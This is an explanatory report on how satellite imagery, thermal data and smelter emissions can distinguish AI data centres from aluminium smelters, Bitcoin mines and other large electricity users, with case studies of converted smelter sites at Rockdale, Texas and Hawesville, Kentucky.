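# Telling AI data centres from aluminium smelters and other heavy industry in satellite and emissions data

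## How smelters and data centres use electricity, and what satellites can measure

Aluminium smelters and AI data centres are among the largest single users of electricity. A smelter passes current through molten salt to make metal. An AI data centre uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Either can draw several hundred megawatts, as much as a fair-sized city, and both need heavy transmission lines and a large substation. An analyst looking at a satellite image therefore can't tell them apart by the power connection alone.

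Several proposed agreements to limit AI training would work only if monitors could find undeclared data centres, those their owners have not reported to the body or states checking the agreement. Monitors can raise a false alarm by mistaking a smelter for a data centre, or miss an undeclared data centre by taking it for a smelter.

### From alumina to metal

All primary aluminium is made by the Hall-Héroult process, invented in 1886. Smelters dissolve alumina, a white powder of aluminium oxide, in molten cryolite, a fluoride salt, and pass a direct current through the mixture. The International Aluminium Institute's *Production process*, a guide from the industry's global trade body, gives the temperature of this bath as around 960–980 °C. Large carbon blocks hanging in the bath serve as the positive electrodes, or anodes, and the vessel's carbon lining serves as the negative electrode. The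 current splits the alumina into aluminium and oxygen. The liquid aluminium sinks to the bottom, where workers siphon it off, and the oxygen reacts with the carbon anodes to form carbon dioxide, gradually consuming them. Qatalum's *Primary Aluminium*, a page of operating data from a smelter in Qatar, reports that each anode lasts 600 hours, or 25 days.

The industry calls the vessel a pot. One pot needs only about four volts but hundreds of thousands of amperes. That combination is awkward to supply, so smelters wire their pots in series, with the current leaving the lining of one and entering the anodes of the next. A long row of pots connected like this is a potline. A gas treatment centre beside the potline draws off the fumes and captures their fluorides on alumina powder.

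A worked example shows the scale. Take a pot that runs at 400,000 amperes (400 kA) and 4.2 volts. Faraday's law of electrolysis fixes the mass of metal that a current can free:

mass = (M × I × t × η) / (z × F)

M is the mass of a mole of aluminium (26.98 grams), I is the current, and t is the time (86,400 seconds for one day). Each aluminium ion needs three electrons, so z is 3. F is the charge on a mole of electrons, 96,485 coulombs. η is the current efficiency, the share of the current that produces metal. It is below 100% mainly because some of the new aluminium reacts back into the bath. With η at 94%, the pot makes 3.03 tonnes a day. It draws 400 kA × 4.2 V = 1.68 MW, so it uses 40.3 megawatt-hours a day, or 13.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium. About 450 such pots make 500,000 tonnes a year and draw roughly 760 MW.

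Figures from real plants support these numbers. Qatalum lists 704 pots at 300 kA and 4.20 volts, with a capacity of 585,000 tonnes a year. The same formula then gives a current efficiency of 94.2% and, again, 13.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The energy figures agree because energy per kilogram depends only on voltage and current efficiency, not on the size of the pot. AP Technology's *AP30/AP40 smelters*, a seller's brochure whose figures are probably favourable, claims more than three tonnes a day from pots above 400 kA, and under 12.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram from the most economical version. The International Aluminium Institute's guide says a pot makes "around a tonne" a day, which would correspond to a current of only about 130 kA, low for a modern plant. The Breakthrough Institute's *A Crossroads for Aluminum and Electrified Heavy Industry* gives pot currents for four smelters.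 The two North American ones, both from 1980, use 220 and 228 kA, and the two newer Chinese ones use 400 and 500 kA.

The 760 MW is the direct-current power used in the potline, and the grid has to deliver somewhat more. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* includes a separate alternating-current measure, which adds the losses in the rectifiers that turn the grid's alternating current into direct current, and the electricity used by auxiliaries such as pollution control. This measure still excludes casting the metal and making the anodes.

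S&P Global (2026) quotes an official of the Aluminum Association, the US trade group, who says that a single smelter needs about 11 terawatt-hours, apparently per year, compared with about 6.6 for the example smelter. At 13.3 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, 11 terawatt-hours would produce more than 800,000 tonnes of aluminium, but the same article says that total US output has fallen to 670,000 tonnes. The official's figure may fit a very large new plant, but it cannot describe a typical one of the four smelters still running in the United States.

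### Where the smelter's energy goes

Only about half of the electricity goes into the chemical reaction. *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance* gives a theoretical minimum of 6.34 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium for a perfectly efficient reaction and 7.05 under more realistic conditions. Most of that energy is stored in the metal and would be released as heat if the aluminium burned. The rest of the 13.3 kilowatt-hours used per kilogram escapes from the pots as waste heat, about 360 to 400 MW for the whole example smelter.

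The lost heat escapes at high temperature. The steel shells around the pots run at up to 350–500 °C, and 30–40% of the lost heat passes through the pot walls. About half leaves through the top. Operators would like to lose less heat, but they need some of this loss because a layer of frozen bath on the inner wall protects the lining from corrosion. Each square metre of wall has to shed 9 to 14 kilowatts to keep that layer solid. If the layer melts, the wall can fail within a working day.

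A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes of aluminium a year also has to bring in large amounts of material by ship, rail or road, and send the metal out. By the chemistry of the reaction, that much aluminium takes about 950,000 tonnes of alumina. It also uses about 250,000 tonnes of anodes, at the more realistic rate of half a kilogram of carbon per kilogram of metal.

### An AI data centre of the same power

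Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre, in Fayetteville, Georgia, is close to the example smelter in size. *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, a site profile that the research group Epoch AI built from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts its IT power at 636 MW. IT power is what the computers use, without cooling and other overheads. For the largest cloud companies, Epoch assumes by default that a whole facility at its peak needs 1.2 times its IT power, which would bring Fairwater Atlanta to about 763 MW.

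Epoch AI estimates that the site holds 769,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases the conversion on operations with 8-bit numbers, of which an H100 can perform at most 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> a second. Because the unit measures computing capacity, the power needed per unit varies with the chip. Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI believes uses Nvidia's newer B200, needs about 830 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent. For the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, Epoch AI lists 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 1,270 watts each. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw roughly 10 MW, but converting megawatts into computing capacity also requires a guess about which chips are installed.

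The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, while racks in data centres that don't run AI commonly use 10. Fans cannot remove such concentrated heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it to machinery outdoors. In one common arrangement, a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, moves the heat to a second loop of water, and part of that water evaporates in a cooling tower. In the other, fans pull outside air across the chiller's coils, which saves water. Diesel generators provide backup power if the main supply fails. The plans for one of the Amazon sites that serve the AI company Anthropic include 238 generators.

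Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, including the electricity that runs its pumps, fans and power supplies. At full load, Fairwater Atlanta would therefore release about 760 MW of heat, roughly twice as much as a smelter with the same electrical demand. Because water carries this heat out of the building, it leaves at tens of degrees, while the shell of a smelter's pot runs at hundreds. A data centre also has no equivalent of the alumina and anodes that a smelter consumes. Once the chips are in place, its main inputs are electricity, some water and fuel for the generators.

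Few data centres are this big yet. Of the 96 AI sites that Epoch AI covers, only four have more than 500 MW of IT power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) covers 403 US facilities in the industry's largest class, known as "hyperscale", and their average capacity is 39.9 MW including cooling. Only the largest data centres, which include the most capable AI sites, can be confused with a big smelter.

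The two industries also compete for the same electricity. S&P Global counts 25 working aluminium smelters in the United States in 2000 and four today, and people in the industry attribute the decline to the price of power. Molly Beerman, finance chief of the aluminium company Alcoa, said that it looks for power at $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour and that data centres pay more than $100. A closed smelter leaves a site with a high-capacity grid connection, and computing companies can outbid almost anyone for it.

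### How steadily each one runs

If total power cannot separate smelters from data centres, the pattern of use over time might. The standard measure is load factor, the average load divided by the peak load over the same period. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Load Factor*, an online glossary entry, defines a value of one as constant demand in every 15-minute interval. Electropedia's *load factor* (1973), part of the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, also allows division by another stated demand instead of the peak, and warns against quoting a load factor without giving both the demand and the period.

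Epoch AI puts data centres' average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Guidi and colleagues use 58% as their central case and test values from 48% to 70%. Both divide average consumption by capacity, the most that a site's equipment could draw, whereas load factor divides it by the site's actual peak, which may never reach capacity. A site built for 1,000 MW that peaks at 800 MW and averages 700 MW runs at 70% of capacity but has a load factor of 0.875. Comparing the published percentages with a smelter's load factor would therefore make data centres look far less steady than they are. The range in Guidi and colleagues is also an assumption about hyperscale facilities in general, so it is weak evidence for a 700 MW campus that trains AI models for weeks on end.

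A potline stays close to 1 because its heat balance tolerates only modest changes in current. Too much current melts the frozen layer, and too little for too long lets the bath itself begin to solidify. Restarting a stopped potline is slow. Emirates Global Aluminium's plant in the Gulf made an emergency shutdown after damage in the Iran war. On 1 December, Jain (2026) reported in *EGA restarts first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%* that the company did not expect to reach full capacity until the first quarter of 2027. Repairs to war damage account for some of that time, so the case is a poor guide to an ordinary restart, but it shows that a site can have all the buildings of a smelter and, for months, much less than its normal load and fumes.

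### Other large loads

Smelters and data centres are not the only candidates when a big, fairly constant load turns up on a map. The main others are:

- Chlor-alkali plants, which pass current through salt water to make chlorine and caustic soda. They are electrolysis plants like smelters, but their cells run below 100 °C.
- Chip factories, where cleanrooms and vacuum equipment run around the clock. They also release perfluorocarbons, long-lived gases that smelters give off too.
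- Oil refineries, which run continuously but get much of their energy by burning fuel on site.
- Steel mills with electric arc furnaces. Their load is large but jumps with each batch of scrap.
- Cryptocurrency mines, buildings full of computers that do the calculations behind currencies such as Bitcoin. Guidi and colleagues leave them out of their count and note that their hardware and cooling differ from those of a hyperscale data centre.

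The Breakthrough Institute also lists high-purity polysilicon and battery graphite production as electricity-intensive industries, and notes that cells similar to those in aluminium smelters produce magnesium, copper and rare earth metals. Of all these electricity users, cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to distinguish from AI data centres, because they also turn nearly all their electricity into low-temperature heat and have no chemical process that would identify them.

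### What the satellites record

Four kinds of instrument can help distinguish data centres from heavy industry. The examples in the table are the Sentinel satellites of the European Union's Copernicus programme, the American Landsat series and commercial satellites. The revisit times are nominal, and cloud lengthens the wait for a usable image from every instrument except radar.

| Sensor | Example | Pixel size | Revisit time | What it records |
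|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical, fine | Commercial satellites | About 30 cm | To order, often within days | Reflected sunlight: roofs, fans, generators |
| Optical, coarse | Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 days | Reflected sunlight: cleared land, new buildings |
| Thermal infrared | Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 8 days | Radiation from surfaces at everyday temperatures, which gives an estimate of how warm they are |
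| Radar | Sentinel-1 | About 5 × 20 m | 6–12 days | Echoes of the satellite's own microwaves, by day or night: structures and changes in them |
| Gas spectrometer | TROPOMI on Sentinel-5P | 5.5 × 3.5 km | Daily | Column density of gases such as sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide |

Column density is the total amount of a gas between the ground and the top of the atmosphere above a unit of area. One pixel of the gas spectrometer covers about 19 square kilometres, more than five times the site of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Each reading therefore covers a whole district, and the analyst has to work out which chimney the gas came from. A thermal pixel covers a hectare and blends hot equipment with cool roof and car park. A thermal image also does not measure a site's power use in megawatts, because a cooling tower releases much of its heat in water vapour without getting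 very warm itself, and the roof over a smelter's potline hides the pots.

Fine optical images carry most of the weight in practice. Epoch AI relies on three features in combination to tell modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment outside the buildings or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Against a smelter the substation is no help, since a smelter needs one just as large. Generators are a weakening sign, because the biggest AI sites increasingly install far less backup than their peak demand. That leaves the cooling equipment, which reveals not only what a site is but roughly how much power it uses. All the heat has to go out through it, so Epoch can count the units and the fans, estimate how much heat each unit removes, and work back:

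IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

The overhead term allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the method estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The good matches slightly overstate the method's accuracy, since Epoch tuned the model on some of the sites it checks against. Misidentifying equipment also causes a much larger error than miscounting a fan. When Epoch mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

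Some data centres show no obvious cooling from above. Amazon's standard building has no visible fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, although Epoch AI expects the design to become less workable as racks grow denser. Epoch's overview of AI data centers argues that big sites are hard to hide because their cooling systems are so large. That is persuasive for an analyst who already has a reason to look at a particular place, as Epoch usually does. It finds most sites through company announcements, news reports and databases, and it recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that they were in the county. Even with those leads, Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. An analyst looking for an undeclared data centre would have no company announcement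 to work from and would have to pick it out from among the smelters, mills and factories of a whole country.

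## Rockdale and Hawesville: former smelter sites that now house computers

Computing companies took over the land and grid connections of former aluminium smelters at Rockdale in Texas and Hawesville in Kentucky. Because the location and power supply stayed the same while the industry changed, the two sites help to distinguish signs of smelting or computing from signs that any large electricity user would show. Rockdale had Bitcoin-mining computers by 2021 and received its first AI machines in 2026. Hawesville is still a demolition and construction site, and its first AI computers are due in the second half of 2027.

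### Rockdale: Alcoa, Bitcoin, AI

Alcoa ran a smelter at Rockdale for 56 years. According to the Texas Tribune (2019), a coal mine on the property fed a power plant that supplied the smelter, and as many as 2,000 people worked there. Alcoa stopped the smelter in 2008, but the metals news service Fastmarkets reports that the company didn't confirm the closure was permanent until late 2017. The coal plant also shut in 2017. The high-voltage lines and substations remained but had very little left to supply.

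They soon attracted cryptocurrency companies. In 2018 the Chinese firm Bitmain promised to invest $500 million. Texas Public Radio's *Rockdale* (2018) reported that Bitmain would move into the smelter itself, while Fastmarkets wrote that it was renting unused land there. The price of Bitcoin then fell, and Bitmain did not carry out the full plan. A second company, Whinstone, broke ground in November 2019. Riot Platforms, one of the largest American Bitcoin miners, later bought Whinstone.

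Accounts differ on where Riot's computers are. Green and Kazi (2022), in *Cryptocurrency in Texas*, an article for the state's Comptroller, put them in the old Alcoa plant, which they also call a steel plant. Rockdale Municipal Development District's *Whinstone US Breaks Ground to Build the World's Largest Bitcoin Mining Facility* (2019) is more precise, reporting that Whinstone leased 100 acres of greenfield land inside Alcoa's former complex and put up new buildings. An analyst relying on the Comptroller's article would look for the computers in the wrong buildings and might record Alcoa's empty halls as a working data centre.

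Announced capacity was also unreliable. Whinstone planned 300 MW for early 2020 and 1,000 MW by the end of that year. The mine still had 300 MW in October 2021, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Republicans want to make the state the center of the cryptocurrency* (2021). *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article from December 2025, gives its capacity as 700 MW.

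Riot began moving part of the site to AI in 2026. Riot Platforms (2026) said in its second-quarter results that it had delivered 25 MW of IT power to the chip designer AMD and was building another 25 MW. It has also leased 191 MW to an AI developer that it describes only as a "leading frontier AI lab". The first 96 MW is due in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. If cooling and other overheads add 20%, the 25 MW already delivered comes to about 4% of the site's 700 MW, and all the AI capacity under contract to about 40%. Bitcoin mining continues beside the AI computers, and Riot produced 1,587 bitcoin in the second quarter.

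### Hawesville: the same 482 MW for a different product

Century Aluminum made aluminium at Hawesville, on the Ohio River, from 1969 until high energy prices led it to close the smelter in 2022. On 2 February 2026 it sold the property to TeraWulf, a data centre developer. Talks about restarting the smelter were still going on a few months before the sale, according to WKU Public Radio's *Data center developer purchases former western Kentucky aluminum smelter* (2026). Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* gives the price as $200 million in cash plus a 6.8% stake in the subsidiary that is developing the campus. The purchase gave TeraWulf more than 250 acres to build on, a live substation and five transmission lines.

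The data centre uses almost the same electrical connection as the smelter. TeraWulf says in an energy plan filed with the state in August 2026 that the smelter used 482 MW continuously. The data centre's supply contract sets a maximum of 482 MW, delivered over the five 161-kilovolt circuits that served the smelter. The power market's label for the delivery point, "BREC.Century", still includes the aluminium company's name. Someone working from grid records alone would conclude that a smelter was still there.

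The smelter probably did not use 482 MW continuously. OKDiario's *Not even 50% tariffs can save aluminum* (2026), a weak source, gives its capacity as 252,000 tons a year. At that capacity, a constant 482 MW would mean about 16.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of metal, compared with 13.3 at a modern smelter. The plant's age and auxiliary equipment account for some of the difference, but 482 MW looks more like its maximum demand than its average.

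In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic leased the campus, with 401 MW of IT power, for 20 years. Dividing 482 by 401 gives 1.2, the overhead Epoch AI assumes by default for the largest cloud companies. A month earlier TeraWulf had told the state's utility regulator that the buildings would hold about 370 MW, which implies an overhead of 1.3. The owner's two figures differ by 8%, so an outside estimate of Hawesville's IT power can hardly be more exact than that. Demolition was under way in August. By November, according to Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026), the construction company Fluor had signed a contract for three data centre buildings.

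### A smelter from above

The potline halls dominate any image of a smelter. A potline usually fills two parallel halls, because the current that flows down one has to return along the other. Modern pots stand side by side roughly six metres apart, so a smelter with 450 pots, which makes 500,000 tonnes a year, needs about 1,350 metres in each of two halls. A hall is only about 25 to 30 metres wide, so it is around fifty times as long as it is wide, and very few other buildings have that shape. Older smelters tend to have more halls, each shorter. A vent along the ridge of each roof lets out hot air from the pots. Open ground separates the halls, partly because the magnetic field of one row of pots can disturb the liquid metal in the next.

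The rectifier yard is at one end of the halls, and heavy metal bars carry direct current from it to the pots. The gas treatment centres stand alongside or between the halls. From above, they are compact blocks of filters with a stack, connected to the halls by wide ducts.

The rest of the plant handles materials. Alumina arrives by ship, barge or rail and is stored in large silos, often fed by a covered conveyor from the dock or railhead. Many smelters make their own anodes, which requires a store of petroleum coke, tanks of pitch and a long baking furnace with its own stack. In the casthouse, workers cast the metal into ingots or billets, which often sit outdoors in piles that show up as bright rectangles.

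Most of these parts are ambiguous alone, since cement works also have silos, steel mills have long halls, and refineries have far more stacks. Other industries rarely have a pair of very long halls with ridge vents, joined by ducts to banks of filters and by heavy conductors to a rectifier yard. An analyst can check each of those connections in a 30-centimetre image. At Sentinel-2's 10-metre resolution, the halls are still obvious, but the ducts and conductors mostly disappear.

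### What replaces it, and what stays behind

At Hawesville, three large buildings will replace the smelter. TeraWulf told residents at a public meeting in February 2026 that liquid would carry the computers' heat to outdoor coolers with large fans, and that there would be no evaporative cooling towers. It also plans to apply for a permit for backup generators. The smelter employed more than 600 people, while TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 and thinks its tenant may need up to about 95 more, so the car parks should be much emptier.

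| Part of the site | Working smelter | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main buildings | Parallel halls, very long and narrow, with a vent along the ridge | Large rectangular blocks, often several of the same design |
| Power equipment beyond the substation | Rectifier yard at the end of the halls | Smaller transformers spread along the buildings |
| Heat and fumes | Roof vents, ducts, filter blocks, stacks | Rows of fans or cooling towers, on roofs or in yards |
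| Backup power | Nothing that could run a potline | Often rows of diesel generators |
| Materials | Silos, conveyors, coke and pitch stores, stacked metal | Almost none once construction ends |
| Traffic | Constant deliveries of alumina and carbon, metal going out | Mainly staff and maintenance |

On a converted site, though, much of the left-hand column can outlast the industry. Some inherited features are particularly likely to mislead:

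- **The substation and power lines.** They show how much electricity a site could draw. Hawesville's five circuits stayed in place after 2022 with almost nothing to supply, and TeraWulf puts the transmission revenue that the regional utility has lost at about $40 million.
- **The halls.** In an ordinary photograph an idle potline looks much like a working one. Hawesville's smelter was idle for more than three years before the sale. A hall may also have a new user, as Bitmain's plan for Rockdale suggested.
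- **Stacks and silos.** These cost money to pull down and earn nothing when they go, so owners leave them. Rockdale also had a dead coal plant, which an analyst could take for the computers' power supply.

Computers can also share a site with a working smelter. Fastmarkets reports that another cryptocurrency miner leased land from the curtailed part of Alcoa's plant at Massena, New York. At a partly running plant, full silos and fresh stacks of metal would prove that someone was smelting, but not who was using the rest of the power.

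A series of images avoids most of these problems. At Hawesville, it would show an operating smelter until 2022, then an idle one, then demolition in 2026, followed by new blocks with rows of fans. Even Sentinel-2 can show the removal of halls hundreds of metres long. At Rockdale, a series would show sheds going up from late 2019 on empty ground close to the smelter, which an analyst watching only the old halls would have missed.

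### SatVu's thermal image of Rockdale

On 17 December 2025 the British company SatVu released a 3.5-metre-resolution thermal infrared image of a Bitcoin mine at Rockdale. SatVu did not name the mine, but Space.com took it to be Riot's. That is probably right, because SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) calls it the flagship of a Bitcoin mining company. SatVu says the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, revealing which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

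The claim about transformers is the most plausible. A transformer loses a small fraction of the power passing through it, perhaps half a percent, as heat that has to escape through a compact metal tank and its radiators. Under load, these can run tens of degrees hotter than the air. Losses in the windings rise with the square of the current, so a heavily loaded transformer stands out from one that is merely switched on. But a smelter's transformers heat up in the same way. A hot electrical yard shows that a site is running, which is useful to know at a former smelter with a live substation, but it doesn't show which industry is using the power.

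SatVu's identification of chillers is more doubtful. In 2021 the Texas Tribune described a different cooling system at Riot's mine, in which an "evaporative cooling wall" drew outside air past the racks and the hot air left as if through a chimney. Riot may have installed other equipment since, or SatVu may have misidentified what it saw. Anyone who estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI does, needs to identify that equipment correctly.

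SatVu sells these images to investors, and several of its claims go further than the example supports. On its page, SatVu promises monitoring around the clock in any weather, but thermal infrared does not pass through thick cloud. An executive praised thermal data for showing activity "as it occurs", yet the Rockdale image most likely dates from 2023, because SatVu's only satellite failed in December of that year. The image therefore cannot show the AI machines that arrived in 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, also reports a statement that a future group of satellites could offer up to 20 visits a day, which would help greatly.

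SatVu's page gives no temperatures, metered load or error rate, and the articles by Space.com and Lagonsin add no independent test. The obvious test would be to have people judge from a series of images which buildings were working, without seeing the site's electricity meter readings, and then compare their answers with those readings. The series would include hours when the mine had switched off. Until someone publishes such a test, the image is a plausible demonstration by the company selling the imagery.

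One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States once would take about half a million scenes. The instrument therefore suits an analyst who has a short list of sites to check.

### Surface temperature is not heat output

A thermal camera measures radiation, and for a surface at absolute temperature T the radiated power per square metre is:

M = ε × σ × T<sup>4</sup>

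Here σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the material radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Paint, concrete and vegetation have emissivities of around 0.9 or higher.

Suppose a 482 MW data centre has ten hectares of cooling equipment at 35 °C on a 20 °C evening, with an emissivity of 0.95. Each square metre then radiates about 88 watts more than it would at 20 °C, and the whole yard about 9 MW more. That is less than 2% of the heat the site produces. The rest leaves in air that the fans blow upwards, and this air is almost transparent to the camera.

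The temperature of that air is no measure of the heat either. The heat that a stream of air carries away is:

Q = m × c × ΔT

where m is the mass of air per second, c is its heat capacity (about 1,000 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT is how much the air has warmed. To remove 482 MW with a rise of 10 °C, the fans have to move about 48 tonnes of air a second. If they move 96 tonnes, the rise is only 5 °C. The site consumes the same electricity in both cases, apart from the fans, but it looks considerably cooler in the second.

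Evaporation weakens the link further. Each kilogram of water that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules without any rise in temperature, so evaporating 200 kilograms a second could remove the whole 482 MW. The outside of a cooling tower may be only a little warmer than the surrounding air, and on a dry day parts of it can be cooler. A data centre with dry coolers like those planned for Hawesville would therefore look quite different in a thermal image from one with the same load and evaporative towers.

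Roofs can also make thermal images hard to interpret. A dark roof in the Texas summer sun can reach 60 °C or more, well above the temperature of most cooling equipment. A warm roof of bare metal can appear colder than the grass beside it, because metal has low emissivity and mostly reflects the cold sky. Unless the analyst knows the roofing material, the measured temperature may be wrong by tens of degrees.

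Landsat's coarse thermal pixels also dilute the heat signal, since each covers as much ground as more than 800 of SatVu's. A bank of fans 20 metres square fills 4% of a Landsat pixel. If the fans are 20 °C warmer than everything around them, the pixel's average temperature rises by about 0.8 °C, less than the typical difference between a field and a car park. The cooling yard of a very large campus covers several hectares and should be detectable, but a 10 MW data centre could easily be indistinguishable from the background. Even SatVu's 3.5-metre pixels are coarse for this purpose. A large cooling tower fan, 5.5 metres across, spans fewer than two of them, and each fan on an ordinary air-cooled chiller is smaller than one.

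### Potline roofs and cooling yards, by day and by night

Physics gives a fair idea of what each kind of site should look like, though SatVu has not published a matched pair of images. In a smelter, heat leaving through the pot walls warms the air in the hall, which rises and escapes through the ridge vent. Most heat from the top of the pots goes into the fumes, which ducts carry to the gas treatment centre. By day, the sun heats the roof and can mask both effects. At night the roof cools, and a sharp enough image should show a thin warm line along the full length of each hall, with warm ducts leading to the treatment centre and a warm stack.

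At night, a cooling yard should appear as a grid or row of small warm patches beside or on top of the buildings. The roof around rooftop coolers should be relatively cool, since insulation and air conditioning separate it from the computers below. By day the patches may be hard to pick out, and fans that shade a sunlit roof can even look like cool spots. The hours before dawn are the best time to observe either kind of site, because concrete and tarmac take most of the night to lose the day's heat.

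Shape is therefore better evidence than temperature. A straight warm line a kilometre long is hard to explain except as a potline or another very long process building. Scattered warm patches are weaker evidence of a data centre, because cold stores, chip factories and chemical plants also have rows of fans.

Landsat could detect the potline more easily than its pixel size suggests. The ridge vent is only a few metres wide, but the hall's whole roof fills about a quarter of each pixel it crosses. If the roof is 10 °C warmer than the ground at night, a dozen or so pixels in a row will each appear 2 or 3 °C warmer than the surrounding ground on every clear night. But Landsat normally images land in mid-morning, when the sun has already begun to heat the roofs, and collects night scenes mainly on request.

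Repeated thermal images can also show when a site shuts down. A potline cannot be off for more than a few hours without serious damage, so a smelter should look much the same in thermal images from any two nights. A Bitcoin mine can shut down whenever power is expensive or scarce, and Riot received about $10 million in credits for doing so in the second quarter of 2026. If a site is cold on one clear night and warm on the next, that is strong evidence that it is not a smelter. A site that is warm in every image could still be a mine, because a handful of images can easily miss the hours when it is off.

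### Bitcoin mine or AI data centre?

Thermal images do little to distinguish Bitcoin mines from AI data centres, because both turn electricity into the same low-temperature heat. The distinction matters because Bitcoin mining chips can perform only one kind of calculation and cannot train an AI model. In 2025, Riot's 700 MW mine had close to zero H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity. An analyst who mistook it for an AI site and applied the rule of thumb of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents would have estimated about 700,000, nearly as many as at Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta.

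The best visible clues to whether a site houses miners or AI tenants are its buildings, backup power and cooling equipment. A miner loses only a little income when the power fails, so it has little reason to buy backup generators or duplicate cooling, and it can keep its machines in simple sheds cooled by outside air. These sheds are often long and narrow because every rack needs to be near an outer wall, and at coarse resolution they look a bit like short potline halls. AI tenants usually want liquid cooling and a far more dependable power supply. Riot's 191 MW lease is for a "Tier 3" data centre, in which staff can service any power or cooling unit without switching off the computers. This requires spare equipment, much of which stands outdoors.

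Construction costs suggest how large the difference is. TeraWulf expects to pay $9.5–10 million per megawatt of IT power for new AI buildings at Hawesville, excluding the tenant's computers. Particle.news' *Riot Platforms Lands AMD AI Data-Center Lease After Buying Rockdale Site*, a news aggregator's summary, puts the work for AMD's first 25 MW at $89.8 million, or about $3.6 million per megawatt, and describes it as a retrofit. Riot presumably saved money by reusing what was already there, which would also have left less new construction visible in satellite images. By the rule of thumb, 25 MW can power about 25,000 H100-equivalents. That is a substantial AI cluster, and it occupies a corner of a site that anyone would have correctly classified as a Bitcoin mine a year earlier.

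The larger building for the unnamed AI developer should be much easier to recognise, since Riot is designing it for that tenant. High-resolution optical images would be more useful during construction than afterwards, because pipes, chillers and generators sit in the open before crews install them. No image would show which chips go inside. The public knows about the move to AI at both Rockdale and Hawesville because the owners are listed companies that announce large leases to their shareholders.

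## Sulphur dioxide, fluorides and perfluorocarbons from aluminium smelters

Conventional aluminium smelters release three kinds of gas that computers do not. Burning anodes produce sulphur dioxide (SO2), the molten bath gives off fluorides, and perfluorocarbons (PFCs) form when a pot runs short of dissolved alumina. Tracing these gases to a site with long halls and a big substation is good evidence that the site makes metal. If an analyst finds none, the halls may be idle and the electricity going elsewhere, or the instrument may not be sensitive enough to detect a working smelter. To judge which, the analyst needs to know how much of each gas a smelter emits and how small a source the instrument can detect.

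### How much sulphur dioxide a smelter emits

Anodes consist mostly of petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining that contains sulphur. As an anode burns, the sulphur leaves mainly as carbonyl sulphide, which turns into SO2 when it meets air. Aarhaug and Ratvik explain in *Aluminium Primary Production Off-Gas Composition and Emissions* that the gas treatment centre does little to stop this SO2, because hydrogen fluoride sticks to the alumina powder more strongly. The plant also later feeds the powder to the pots, where most of the captured sulphur escapes again. Nearly all the sulphur therefore reaches the air unless the smelter also has a wet scrubber, which washes the gas with seawater or an alkaline solution.

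A short formula gives the annual total:

SO2 = P × a × s × 2

P is the metal produced, a is the weight of anode burned per tonne of metal, and s is the share of sulphur in the anode. The factor of 2 accounts for a molecule of SO2 weighing twice as much as the sulphur atom in it. The value of a is about 0.42, less than the roughly half a tonne of anode a smelter needs per tonne of metal, because workers replace each block before it has burned away and recycle the stub.

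The sulphur content varies from plant to plant. *The Aluminum Paradox* (Steinzor and Phillips, 2023), a report from an American environmental group, lists limits or permitted levels of 2%, 2.5% and 3% sulphur for the coke at three US smelters. Aarhaug and Ratvik put most anodes at 1.5–2%, which gives 12–16 kilograms of SO2 per tonne of aluminium. The US figures are for coke alone, and the pitch that binds an anode contains less sulphur, so the 3% case below is probably a little high.

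| Smelter | SO2 per year |
|---|---|
| 500,000 tonnes of metal, 3% sulphur | 12,600 tonnes |
| 500,000 tonnes of metal, 2% sulphur | 8,400 tonnes |
| 500,000 tonnes of metal, 1.5% sulphur | 6,300 tonnes |
| 500,000 tonnes of metal, 2% sulphur, wet scrubber that removes 90% | 840 tonnes |
| 250,000 tonnes of metal, 2–3% sulphur | 4,200–6,300 tonnes |

These totals exclude emissions from the furnaces in which many smelters bake their own anodes. EPA (1995), a reference document from the US environmental regulator, lists these furnaces as another source of SO2 and fluorides.

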